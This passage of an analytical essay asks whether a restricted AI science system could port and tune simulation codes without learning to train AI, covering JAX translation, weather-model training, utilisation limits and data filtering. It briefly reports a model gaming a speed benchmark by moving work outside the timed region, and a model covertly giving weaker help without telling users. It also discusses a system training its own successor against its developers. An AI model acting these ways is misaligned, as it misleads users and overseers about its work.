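Estimating a model's derivatives with central finite differences takes 2*p* runs for *p* parameters. Automatic differentiation, which training frameworks use to compute gradients, gets all the derivatives in one backward pass through the program. Most Fortran models don't support it, which is one reason to translate them to JAX.

*Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine, 2026) describes a differentiable translation of CLM-ml, a 19,000-line Fortran model of how layers of leaves exchange heat, water and carbon dioxide with the air. Agents running on Claude translated each module after the modules it depends on, and compared the translated module's output with recorded Fortran results. People spent about 10 to 15 hours overseeing the work on the gradients.

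That stage turned up 48 bugs, and 17 of them had the same cause. Where the code chooses between two formulas, JAX differentiates both. If the unused formula divides by zero, JAX multiplies its infinite derivative by zero and gets "not a number". The fix was to keep the divisor above 10⁻³⁰. People who build neural networks in JAX run into the same problem.

The hardest bugs came from solvers that search for a value *x* satisfying an equation F(x, θ) = 0. In one of them, differentiating through every step of the search gave a gradient of about 10¹⁴⁵. The agents instead differentiated the equation at its solution:

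dx/dθ = −(∂F/∂θ) / (∂F/∂x)

For F = x² − θ, for example, this gives 1/(2x), the derivative of a square root, however the solver found *x*.

The final gradients agreed with the two-run method to within 0.01%. A backward pass took 4.4 times as long as one run of the model, so it was faster than the two-run method for three or more parameters. In a calibration test, a search that used gradients recovered three parameters in fewer than 50 evaluations, while a search without them needed about eight times as many. But the test covered one orchard at one moment, and the model itself generated the target data.

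The gain in speed is less clear. In their February 2026 slides, *Neurosymbolic Translation Pipeline of CLM-ml to JAX*, Lahlou, Kudapa and colleagues expected the GPU version to be 25 to 50 times faster. The later paper reports that it is 24 times faster for 2,048 runs, but also gives times of 11.4 milliseconds per run on the GPU and about 54 for the Fortran, a speedup of only about 4.7 times.

In *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the much larger Community Land Model and ran it for five simulated years over the whole globe. On one GPU, their version was 2.6 to 4.0 times as fast as the Fortran version on 64 processor cores, depending on the Fortran compiler. They also computed gradients back through 100 time steps, and about 96% of these gradients were within 1% of the values from repeated runs.

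A system that can do this work can already write the core of a training program, which defines an error, computes its gradient and adjusts the parameters. That code is the same whether the parameters describe leaves or are the weights of a network.

### Learned substitutes for simulations

Scientists also replace parts of a simulation with neural networks. They run a detailed model, store its inputs and outputs, and train a network to reproduce the outputs. The network then replaces the slow calculation in a coarser model. *legoESM* (Gentine, Balwada and colleagues, 2026) describes an Earth system model that AI agents wrote mostly in JAX. A user can swap a single process or the entire atmosphere for a learned version.

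These substitutes are fast, but even small errors can build up over long runs because the errors in one time step become part of the input to the next. Gentine and colleagues note that models with learned parts are prone to instability if the network was trained separately, and that purely learned weather models tend to drift. One remedy is to train the network inside the running model, so that it learns from the errors it causes several steps later. This requires computing gradients through both the physics and the network.

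A substitute for one cloud process may be small enough to train on a single GPU with a short PyTorch program. The scientist then needs to know how training works, but very little about the communication and scheduling that a training framework handles.

### Weather models trained on supercomputers

Replacing a whole weather model takes a much larger network. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku et al., 2025) describes a forecasting model from Argonne National Laboratory that was trained on four decades of global weather records. *ORBIT* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) describes a general weather and climate model built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi et al., 2025) presents a successor that adds fine detail to coarse climate data.

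| | AERIS | ORBIT | ORBIT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network | 80 billion weights | 113 billion weights | 10 billion weights |
| Most GPUs used | 60,480 (with 40 billion weights) | 49,152 | 32,768 |
| Parallel method the team wrote | SWiPe | Hybrid-STOP | TILES |

Meta's Llama 3 run used fewer GPUs, but used them for 54 days. The figures for the weather models come mainly from scaling tests. At full scale, the 40-billion-parameter AERIS would process its 3 million training samples in less than a day.

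All three teams had to write part of a training framework. AERIS divides the weather map into square windows, and in each layer a point exchanges information only with points in its own window. The windows shift every second layer, so information gradually spreads across the globe. SWiPe assigns different windows to different nodes, splits the work on each window among the GPUs within a node, and distributes the layers through pipeline parallelism. One copy of the 40-billion-parameter network occupies 720 nodes (36 × 20), and the full machine holds 14 copies.

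Hybrid-STOP combines tensor parallelism with sharding, in which ranks split the weights among themselves and gather them when needed. It saves memory by gathering only part of a layer's weights at a time. Wang, Liu and colleagues wrote it because existing methods were mostly designed for language models on NVIDIA GPUs with fast links, but Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer has AMD GPUs. TILES splits a large map into tiles, so the computation needed to compare points grows in proportion to the map's size rather than its square.

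Much of this work would be familiar from simulation codes. On Argonne's Aurora, the AERIS team used MPI to send data while the GPUs kept calculating. When they tried this on other machines, the program hung or ran slowly with MPI and deadlocked with the GPU makers' libraries. AERIS shows that a science laboratory may ask for a training framework, but it can't show that knowledge of simulation codes is enough to write one, because the team also had experience training language models with Megatron and DeepSpeed.

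### What training a language model adds

Five parts of training a large language model are missing from the tasks in the earlier sections. People learn all of them mainly by training models and comparing the results.

**Learning rate and batch size.** The learning rate usually starts low, rises to a peak, and falls again towards the end of training. For AERIS, it rose to 0.0005 over the first 50,000 images, stayed there, and fell to zero over the last 100,000. Good values for the learning rate and batch size depend on the network and its size, so developers try several on small models and work out how to adjust them for the large one.

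The batch size is the number of examples in each step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but with diminishing returns. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), describe the trade-off with two formulas:

steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_c/B)

examples needed = E_min × (1 + B/B_c)

Here *B* is the batch size and *B*_c, the critical batch size, depends on how noisy the gradients are. Suppose a team that trains at *B* = *B*_c adds enough GPUs to make the batch ten times larger. The number of steps falls from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, so training is only about 1.8 times faster. An HPC engineer would measure ten times as many examples per second and see busy GPUs in a profiler, although most of the extra work is wasted. Hatanpää and colleagues designed SWiPe partly to use more GPUs without a larger batch.

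**Loss spikes.** The loss sometimes jumps during a large training run, and it may not recover. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 20 spikes in the training of Google's 540-billion-parameter language model. The team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. Training on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint caused no spike, so the data alone wasn't the cause.

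ORBIT's developers, Wang, Liu and colleagues, prevented one known cause of training failure. Transformers calculate scores that determine how much each part of the input influences the others. In an earlier vision model with 22 billion weights, these scores became so large that training failed. ORBIT uses the remedy adopted for that model, which rescales the numbers that go into the scores. Small models often train without such problems, so developers learn these remedies from their own large runs or from other teams' accounts.

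**Data mixture.** Developers decide how much web text, computer code, mathematics and other material to include, and how often to repeat the best material. They compare small models trained on different mixtures, although the best mixture for a small model may not suit a large one. Weather teams make a few similar choices. ORBIT combines ten sets of climate simulations, and AERIS gives more weight to errors near the ground. Physics helps with some of these choices. For example, cells on a latitude–longitude grid cover less area near the poles, so they should count for less. Developers have no comparable rule for deciding how much computer code to include.

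**Predicting large runs from small ones.** A large run is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so developers fit a curve to many smaller runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues did this with more than 400 language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with *N* weights that learns from *D* tokens (words or pieces of words), they estimated

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

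Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to learn from less text. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, and the fitted loss formula predicts a loss of 1.99. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens takes similar compute, and the predicted loss is 1.94. Hoffmann's group trained that smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on most tests. Later researchers refitted the same data and got different constants, so the predicted losses are less exact than two decimal places suggest.

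A numerical scientist would recognise the method, because simulation errors also often shrink as a power of the grid spacing. Theory usually gives the exponent for a simulation, but researchers have to find it by experiment for a neural network. Weather researchers have begun to study these power laws for their own networks, for instance in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026).

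**Reinforcement learning on generated text.** After learning to predict text, a language model can improve by attempting problems. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each question. A program or another model then gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25, so the first has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

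Reinforcement learning shares some engineering problems with scientific computing. Answers vary in length, so some GPUs finish early and wait, as they do when a simulation divides its work unevenly. The framework also has to keep sending new weights to the GPUs that generate the answers. But developers must design rewards that the model can't earn by cheating, a problem that FESOM2's developers never faced. Developers learn to do this by reading the model's answers and fixing the scoring when a shortcut earns a high score.

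The first four of these have counterparts in the training of weather models. A restricted science system that learned from papers such as *AERIS* and *ORBIT* would learn about learning-rate schedules and a remedy for unstable training, which it would not learn from ocean codes alone. Reinforcement learning on text has no counterpart in any of the scientific work described here.

### The utilisation ceiling

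Knowledge of this kind is only part of what improves AI systems, so it matters how much engineering skill could add without it. Utilisation, the share of a processor's peak arithmetic rate that goes into the necessary calculations of training, sets one limit:

largest possible speed-up = 1/utilisation

A run that uses 40% of a machine's peak speed could become at most 2.5 times faster doing the same calculations in the same number format on the same machine. AERIS used 38.4% of the peak with 40 billion weights, so it could become at most 2.6 times faster. With 1.3 billion weights it used 21.6%, which puts the limit at 4.6 times.

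No real program reaches its limit. Hatanpää and colleagues blame inefficient kernels, communication that they couldn't hide behind calculation, and GPUs that sit idle in the pipeline. In a simple pipeline with *p* stages and *m* examples per copy of the network, the idle share is

(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

At the start of each training step, the last stage waits for the first example to reach it, and at the end the first stage runs out of work. In the 40-billion-weight AERIS, with 20 stages and 140 examples, this leaves stages idle 12% of the time. In the 80-billion-weight version, with 26 stages and 52 examples, they are idle 32% of the time, which probably explains much of its lower utilisation of 24%. More examples per step would reduce the idle time but enlarge the batch, so the engineer has to know how large the batch can get before training suffers.

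Two kinds of improvement fall outside this limit. One is using shorter number formats, which raises the peak itself. Recent NVIDIA GPUs do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The other is reducing the time when a cluster isn't training at all. Meta's method of restarting failed groups, for example, gave a run on 100,000 GPUs about 1.8 times as much training per day.

Better algorithms, by contrast, keep reducing the amount of calculation needed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a factor of 2.8 per year (plausible range 1.8 to 5.3). At the central estimate, raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would give the same gain as about eleven months of algorithmic progress, and it could happen only once. Raising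 it from 40% to 50% would match less than three months.

Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that AI algorithms improved less steadily than a yearly rate suggests. Most of the gains they could account for came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the earlier design grows with computing power. Progress on small models was much slower. A developer who lacks the engineering to train at large scale would therefore miss part of the benefit of better algorithms.

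### Anthropic's training-code task

A limit of 2.5 seems hard to reconcile with a result in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the task as using a small language model whose training code runs only on CPUs. The card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the later scores.

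| | Average speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3 |
| Skilled person, in four to eight hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.9 |

The starting code must have been slow. If the faster versions did the same arithmetic in the same number format, the original used at most 1/52 of the processor's peak, or about 2%. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparisons between models and with a person are more informative, although a person given more than eight hours might also get well beyond a factor of 4.

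In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded invalid attempts like these from the score, and people checked the best attempts.

The task requires a programmer to measure a program, find its slow parts and rewrite them, much as the oceanographer's assistant did with her heat-and-salt loop. It doesn't involve GPUs, communication between them or recovery from failures, and the goal is fixed in advance. A restricted science system that was good at tuning simulation codes would probably do well on it. The result is therefore better evidence of skill at program optimisation than of the ability to develop AI.

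### Bottleneck or minor part

Infrastructure might still be the bottleneck in AI research. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, the pace of research depends on how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets the results, and engineering improves both even if it never produces a new idea. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a debugging setting in about two hours, and the company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

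The other possibility is that infrastructure is necessary but contributes little once a developer has enough of it. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview supports this. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the model as without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Yet Anthropic judged that the model could not double the pace of AI progress. It expects each further increase in research effort to add less, so doubling the pace would take far more than doubling productivity. Staff listed research judgement and checking results among the model's weaknesses.

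The disagreement is largely about how much of AI research is engineering. Removing all of the engineering work would at most double the pace of research if it makes up half the total, but could raise the pace tenfold if it makes up nine tenths and there is enough computing power for the extra experiments. Anthropic believes that choosing a direction is less than a tenth of the work, but its assessment of Mythos Preview suggests that this small share limits the pace of the rest. These are one company's judgements of its own models, and they concern developers who already have good engineers. A group that knows how to train small models but can't run a large cluster would gain much more from the same help with engineering.

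Anthropic has treated this knowledge as worth restricting. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, when it launched in 2026, gave deliberately weaker help with building highly capable AI, including distributed training infrastructure, without notifying users. Anthropic has since changed the restriction. A laboratory that wanted help with a weather model like AERIS might well have run into the original restriction, because software that spreads a transformer over thousands of GPUs looks much the same whether the network predicts weather or text.

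## Leaving these tasks to people, compilers or fixed tools

A restricted science system doesn't have to do everything a computational scientist asks. Its developers could limit it to returning predictions, or to writing equations that a compiler turns into parallel code. They could let it use only libraries and job scripts that people maintain, or have it leave the engineering to human engineers or a separate general coding model. These arrangements would differ greatly in how well they handled the oceanographer's four requests that week.

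| Request | Predictions only | Equations and a compiler | Fixed libraries and templates | Engineers or a general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port the Fortran model to GPUs | No | After a rewrite in the compiler's language | Only the parts a library covers | Yes |
| Speed up the heat-and-salt loop | No | As far as the compiler's own optimisations go | Only if a faster routine exists | Yes |
| Run a finer grid on 500 GPUs | No | Yes, but someone else writes the job script | Yes, if the model already runs in parallel | Yes |
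| Find out why the run hangs | No | Only if her equations are at fault | It can collect evidence for an engineer | Yes |

### A system that only predicts

The oceanographer would give this system the present state of the ocean and get back a forecast of its state one week ahead. Learned weather models such as AERIS already do this for the atmosphere. They only take in and return arrays of numbers, so they can't be used to write a training framework. This arrangement therefore separates science from AI engineering more completely than any of the others.

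The laboratory itself would still need a training framework to build the system, as the AERIS team did, and probably also a conventional model such as SCREAM, the American atmosphere model written in Kokkos. In their slides *Organizational Strategies that Helped SCREAM Win the Gordon Bell*, Bertagna, Beydoun and colleagues hope to keep developing a physics-based model with kilometre-scale cells and to use learned imitations of it for simulations spanning thousands of years. Someone would have to keep the physics-based model working on each new generation of GPUs.

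The oceanographer would also lose the ability to change the physics. If she has a new formula for how eddies mix heat, she can't use a network trained on the old model's output to find out what the formula would do. She would have to add the formula to the old model, run it, and train another network on the results. None of her four requests was for a forecast, which is where a prediction-only system is most useful, because the question stays the same every day and there are decades of records to learn from.

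### From an equation to GPU code

In the second arrangement, the system writes in a special-purpose language, which can express only certain kinds of calculation, and a compiler produces the parallel program. Devito is such a language, embedded in Python, for equations solved on regular grids. Heat spreading along a line obeys the equation

∂u/∂t = a × ∂²u/∂x²

where *u* is the temperature and *a* measures how well the material conducts heat. Once the user has defined the grid and the field `u`, the Devito program is

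```
heat = Eq(u.dt, a * u.dx2)
step = Eq(u.forward, solve(heat, u.forward))
Operator(step).apply(time_M=steps, dt=dt)
```

The first line states the equation. In the second, Devito replaces the derivatives with differences between neighbouring cells and solves for the next value of `u`. This gives the heat formula from the opening section, with *c* = *a*Δt/*h*² for cells of width *h*. The third line compiles and runs the formula.

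Devito's compiler rewrites the equations in several stages, removing repeated calculations, dividing the loops into tiles and making them parallel (Luporini and Louboutin, 2018, *Architecture and performance of Devito, a system for automated stencil computation*). It can also add halo exchanges in several patterns without any change to the user's program, according to *Automated MPI-X code generation for scalable finite-difference solvers* (2023). *GPU Support for Automatic Generation of Finite-Differences Stencil Kernels* (2019) describes running Devito's loops on GPUs by passing them to another library, OPS, which uses CUDA. Each GPU thread then applies the heat formula to one cell, as in the Kokkos loop shown earlier, but the user never has to look at the generated code. People have used Devito for seismic work, such as simulating waves through rock (*Pyroclast*, 2026).

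PSyclone, the compiler behind the UK Met Office's LFRic model, leaves more of the program to the scientist. She writes kernels for a single vertical column of air and the algorithms that call them, and labels how each kernel uses its data (*Multigrid preconditioners for the mixed finite element dynamical core*, 2020). PSyclone uses the labels to work out where the program needs a halo exchange, and inserts the MPI calls. LFRic ran without parallelism for many months while its developers built the first version of PSyclone. Within two weeks of getting the full version, they could run the model on 220,000 processor cores (*LFRic*, 2018).

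GT4Py is a Python-based language for weather and climate models. Bianco, Ehrengruber and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON*, used it for ICON, a weather and climate model that German and Swiss institutions develop. They rewrote its dynamical core, the part that solves the equations of air motion. ICON divides the globe into triangles. To find how fast a quantity ψ changes across an edge, it subtracts the values in the two adjoining triangles and divides by a length *l*:

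gradient = (ψ₁ − ψ₀)/l

The formula in GT4Py is almost the same, with `E2C` standing for the table that lists the cells next to each edge:

```
return (psi(E2C(1)) - psi(E2C(0)))/lhat
```

In ICON's Fortran, the same formula sits inside nested loops, with OpenMP and OpenACC directives and a compile-time switch that swaps the order of two loops. GT4Py leaves all of that to the compiler. It first records which values the formula needs, and may merge the formula with others that use its result. A second tool, DaCe, then represents the program as a graph of data movements. It fuses kernels, rearranges arrays and selects what to keep in fast memory before generating the GPU code.

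The new core ran 20–30% faster than the Fortran version with OpenACC, on up to 1,600 GPUs. A separate step that smooths the flow ran up to 50% faster. The core takes about half the running time, so a whole simulation of atmosphere and land ran 10–15% faster, and one that included the ocean ran 10% faster. Python is slow, but here it only launches the kernels, and it finishes long before the GPU has run them. The Fortran version used OpenACC directives rather than hand-written CUDA, so the comparison doesn't show how close the compiler comes to the best possible code.

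*Performance Portability Explained* (Hörold, Mania and colleagues, 2026) compared seven programming approaches, including directives, Kokkos and GT4Py, on a smaller part of ICON that computes how water vapour, rain, snow and ice turn into each other. On a given GPU, the versions mostly ran within a factor of two of each other, and almost every approach was fastest on some machine or problem size. A science system that wrote only GT4Py would therefore usually lose little speed.

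A restricted system would also need to know much less about AI engineering. GT4Py's main operations combine neighbouring values (stencils) or work up and down a column of air, so the language is poorly suited to the large matrix products of a transformer. Some neural networks are easier to express in this style, and Luporini and Louboutin list convolutional networks among the uses of stencils. ICON's Python core has experimental support for JAX, which its developers see as a route to machine learning, but a restricted system could not use it.

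### Old codes and new hardware

The oceanographer's model is in Fortran, which most of these compilers can't read. Using GridTools, a related language, requires rewriting the model and takes considerable expertise (*Report on the performance portability demonstrated*, 2019). For the American dynamical core FV3, developers rewrote even the code that calls the kernels, to avoid mixing Python with Fortran (*Productive Performance Engineering for Weather and Climate Modeling with Python*, 2022). Bianco's group avoided rewriting the calling code by building a small tool that lets ICON's Fortran call the Python core. They say special-purpose languages have seen little use partly because the surrounding program usually had to follow the language's conventions and be repaired whenever those changed.

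Some tools can reuse old code. PSyclone can add OpenMP or OpenACC to the existing loops of the ocean model NEMO, according to *A shared compilation stack for distributed-memory parallelism in stencil DSLs* (2024). It uses transformations made for NEMO, so FESOM2, which has an irregular mesh, would probably need its own. DaCe can also read Fortran directly.

The restricted system could do the rewrite itself. Translating Fortran into GT4Py requires understanding the old code and its physics, but much less knowledge of GPUs than a Kokkos port. Hörold and colleagues' project divided the work similarly. A computational scientist wrote the GT4Py version and reproduced the Fortran results, and performance engineers then made it faster, mostly by changing how GT4Py and DaCe generate code. The GT4Py version of this one component needed three to four person-months of support. However, there is little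 public GT4Py code to learn from, and the models in *CommBench* often failed on unfamiliar libraries.

Compiler developers have to add support for new hardware, and the science system can only wait until they do. Hörold and colleagues could not test two of the seven approaches, OpenACC and the parallel features of standard C++, on AMD's MI300 because the compilers did not support them well enough. GT4Py has only a small group of developers. It also handled small changes to the program, such as swapping two loops, but broke easily under large ones.

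### Performance faults below the interface

Some causes of slow code are invisible in the equations. FESOM2, for example, needed work beneath Kokkos to stop it copying whole fields through the host. Lapillonne, Hupp and colleagues (2026), in *Operational numerical weather prediction with ICON on GPUs (version 2024.10)*, describe several such causes in the OpenACC version of ICON. They timed a one-hour forecast on eight A100 GPUs after each of these changes:

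| Change | Running time afterwards (seconds) |
|---|---|
| First working GPU version | 125.6 |
| Better compiler settings | 117.0 |
| CPU no longer waits for each kernel to finish | 115.3 |
| Small functions copied into the loops that call them | 113.2 |
| Groups of kernels recorded once and replayed (CUDA Graphs) | 107.4 |
| Neighbouring ranks placed on the same node | 106.3 |
| Shorter numbers in the dynamical core | 96.7 |
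| Shorter numbers in the radiation calculation | 95.8 |

The final version was 5.5 times as fast as the same number of CPUs. Lower-precision numbers account for about a third of the saving since the first GPU version, and choosing where to use them is mainly a job for scientists. The other changes require knowledge of compilers, GPUs or the job scheduler. CUDA Graphs are also available in PyTorch, so an engineer who had used them for ICON could apply them to a neural network.

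These savings mattered to MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, which has to finish each 33-hour forecast within 3,000 seconds. When it began using the GPU version in May 2024, some of the improvements were still missing and a forecast took about 3,200 seconds on two nodes, so each of the 11 forecasts in a set had to run on three. With all the improvements, a forecast took 2,642 seconds on two nodes, which reduces the nodes needed for a set from 33 to 22.

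A compiler can't always choose the right optimisation. ICON's GPU code sped up when it skipped cells without active cloud processes, although Hörold and colleagues had expected it to slow down because neighbouring threads would follow different paths. Clouds clump together, so nearby threads usually all skip their cells or all calculate. The group had to try both versions to find out which was faster.

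### Fixed libraries and job templates

In the third arrangement, people write and maintain a set of routines and job scripts, and the system can only choose among them and fill in the values. When the oceanographer asks for a finer grid on 500 GPUs, the system enters the grid, the number of nodes and the time limit, and the computing centre's template supplies everything else.

EAMxx, the code base that includes SCREAM, already has part of what this would require. Its settings are in a readable file with a section for each physical process (Donahue 2024, *SCREAM*). The software checks every entry strictly, and users can change settings with a single command. In the older format, the model detected conflicting options only if a developer had written a check for them. A restricted system could use such a file without access to the source code.

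Templates work well for problems that have the same answer every time. ICON's improved rank placement is one extra option in the Slurm script, so once one engineer finds it, a template can pass it on to every later user. Templates would also cover many help-desk questions about node counts and job submission. A fixed tool can handle communication as well. ICON's Python core uses GHEX for its halo exchanges, a library that can send the data with MPI, NCCL or other software. The system would call GHEX and never have to use NCCL directly.

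But a library doesn't always fit the program that calls it. ICON uses a radiation library called ecRad, which arranges its data differently from the rest of the model and needs a lot of memory because it handles about 300 wavelengths at each grid point. Lapillonne's group had to write code that passes the grid to ecRad in batches large enough to keep the GPU busy but small enough to fit in its memory. A system that could only call ecRad could not have written this code, so an engineer would have to write it.

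A fixed tool can't diagnose a new hang. The job template could save time by recording each rank's call stack when output stops and sending the records to an engineer, but the oceanographer's work would still stop until the engineer replied.

### Engineers or a separate coding model

In the last arrangement, the system handles the science and leaves the engineering to people, compilers or fixed tools. The oceanographer can get all four of her requests done this way, but the science and the engineering are hard to separate. Hörold and colleagues illustrate this with the sum *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. The order of the additions doesn't matter to a scientist. A specialist in numerical methods may want ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d* to limit rounding errors, while a performance engineer may prefer (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*) because the processor can do both inner sums at once. Hörold and colleagues consider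 a complete separation between science and performance work unrealistic in any of the seven approaches.

The restricted system could still answer the scientific questions that engineers run into. For example, Hörold's group had to ask cloud experts whether their code could leave out tiny amounts of snow and ice, which changes the results slightly. Answering that question requires no knowledge of GPUs. The system could also write the tests and set the tolerances.

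Human teams need time to learn to work this way. Bertagna and colleagues think SCREAM benefited from having atmospheric physicists, computer scientists and mathematicians work together. The team fixed bugs quickly, but its members needed many meetings and had to learn about each other's work. In a talk, Bertagna (2025) describes a language barrier between scientists who knew Fortran but not C++ and programmers who knew no atmospheric science. Nobody fully understood the old code, partly because some of the people who knew it had retired.

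A general coding model would be quicker, but someone would then have to control what passes between it and the science system. If the science system can send the general model any text, it can request a training framework. A fixed form that accepts only, for example, a source file, some reference results and a tolerance would limit this. The science system should also get back only the program's output or a compiled program, because finished source code would show it how to write the parts it was not supposed to learn.

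### What the work costs without AI

Koldunov and colleagues argue that people who know the science and can also port, tune and test code are the scarce resource in porting models. Published figures for how much time this work takes them are rare. Donahue reports that rewriting SCREAM in Kokkos took six full-time staff about 4.5 years, or about 27 person-years if all six worked throughout. The rewrite was more than a port, since it included new systems for memory, testing and settings. But Sandia National Laboratories had already moved a simpler version of the dynamical core to Kokkos, and the radiation package came from outside.

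Lapillonne's group do not give a staff figure for the ICON port, but they report that the parts used for weather forecasting have about 660,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of OpenACC directives. If each directive took between one and four hours, including tests and debugging, and a person works 1,600 hours a year, the port would have taken between 8 and 33 person-years. With the same density of directives, the 74,000 lines of FESOM2 would need about 1,500 directives.

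| Port | Staff time (person-years) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SCREAM, rewritten in Kokkos | 27 | Donahue's figures, with six people throughout |
| ICON forecasting code, directives | 8–33 | Assumes one to four hours per directive |
| FESOM2, directives | 1–4 | The same assumption |
| FESOM2, Kokkos port with an AI assistant | 0.5 | Assumes three experts working full time for two months |

The last row is probably generous, since Koldunov and colleagues say the port took weeks, although their version is not yet complete. Only the first row uses a published staff figure, and the guess about hours per directive could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, doing such a port by hand would probably take a group years of extra staff time. If the group could use a general coding model for the engineering, the restriction would add little work beyond keeping the two systems apart.

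Some groups have chosen to avoid the larger rewrite. MeteoSwiss needed a GPU version of ICON before its next supercomputer and forecasting system were due, and Lapillonne and colleagues were not sure a GT4Py version would be ready in time. They also expected other ICON developers to accept directives more readily. Developers would be similarly reluctant to adopt a restricted system that worked only in special-purpose languages.

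### If general models already do this work

The strongest objection to restricting a science system is that general coding models already do these tasks. One ported FESOM2, and NSF NCAR is testing others on its own codes. Anyone who wants help with a training framework can ask the same kind of model. Leaving the skills out of one science system would therefore do very little to make them less available, and that system's users would have to find another way to do these tasks.

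Supporters of the restriction can reply that they want to limit what that particular system can do. If a laboratory builds a system that is much better at science than any general model, and isn't sure that the system's goals are safe, it would matter whether the system could train a successor by itself, even if thousands of other systems can write an all-reduce. But without the restriction, the system might also have been better at engineering than the general models. In that case, the restriction would deprive people of a skill they couldn't get elsewhere.

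The reply is convincing for a system that might act against its developers, but weaker for theft or misuse. A thief who stole the science system could use a general model for the missing engineering, and so could the laboratory's own staff if they wanted to train a successor. The reply also depends on the science system having no access to a general model. If a laboratory connected the two without checking the science system's requests, that system could use most of the engineering skills the laboratory had left out.

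## Removing training knowledge while keeping scientific computing

A science system that leaves its engineering to people or other models may still know how to do that engineering. To build one that can't train a successor by itself, developers would have to keep that knowledge out of it while keeping it good at the parallel programming that simulations need. STEM AI, the proposal in the opening section, left out only knowledge of people. Data filtering is the main method for leaving out a subject, and nearly all published experiments with it concern biology or medicine.

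### Filtering documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. They worked in five steps:

1. They defined the subject with 24,453 documents about it. A language model extracted key terms from these to make a blocklist.
2. They searched the training data for the terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. About 92% of documents passed. In one version, a small classifier then reread the flagged documents from the last phase of training and cleared some of them.
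3. They removed the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for the last phase. With the classifier, the second figure fell to 5.0%.
4. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the same amount as an unfiltered model.
5. They tested the models on the removed subject, on ordinary biology and on unrelated subjects.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so O'Brien's group dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a version of the test that scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss outside biology, although *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, reports slight falls on a general knowledge test when the filter removed every flagged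 document.

The second step would be much harder for training frameworks. "Loss scaling" would be a safe term for the blocklist, but "rank", "all-reduce" and "checkpoint" are common in MPI tutorials, and any two of them would be enough to flag a tutorial. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien's filter caught 98% of the documents it targeted, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. If a filter for framework material were equally accurate and the training data contained 100,000 such documents, it would miss 2,000 of them and remove about 125,000 documents on other subjects. Many of those would probably be about scientific computing, the subject most easily mistaken for the target.

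### Filtering passages, and the damage to neighbouring subjects

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using a classifier to label each token as medical or not. During training, the model either saw the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or saw a placeholder instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

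In models with 521 million weights, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the document-filtered model with 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

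The classifier has to use context, since "virus" can be a term from medicine or computer security, and "gradient" can mean the slope of the sea surface or the derivative of a training loss. But context doesn't always separate scientific-computing skills from AI-training skills. In Boyle and colleagues' paper, the same two changes sped up a quark simulation code and Baidu's code for summing gradients. A token filter could hide the passages on neural networks, but a model could still learn both changes from the passages on quarks.

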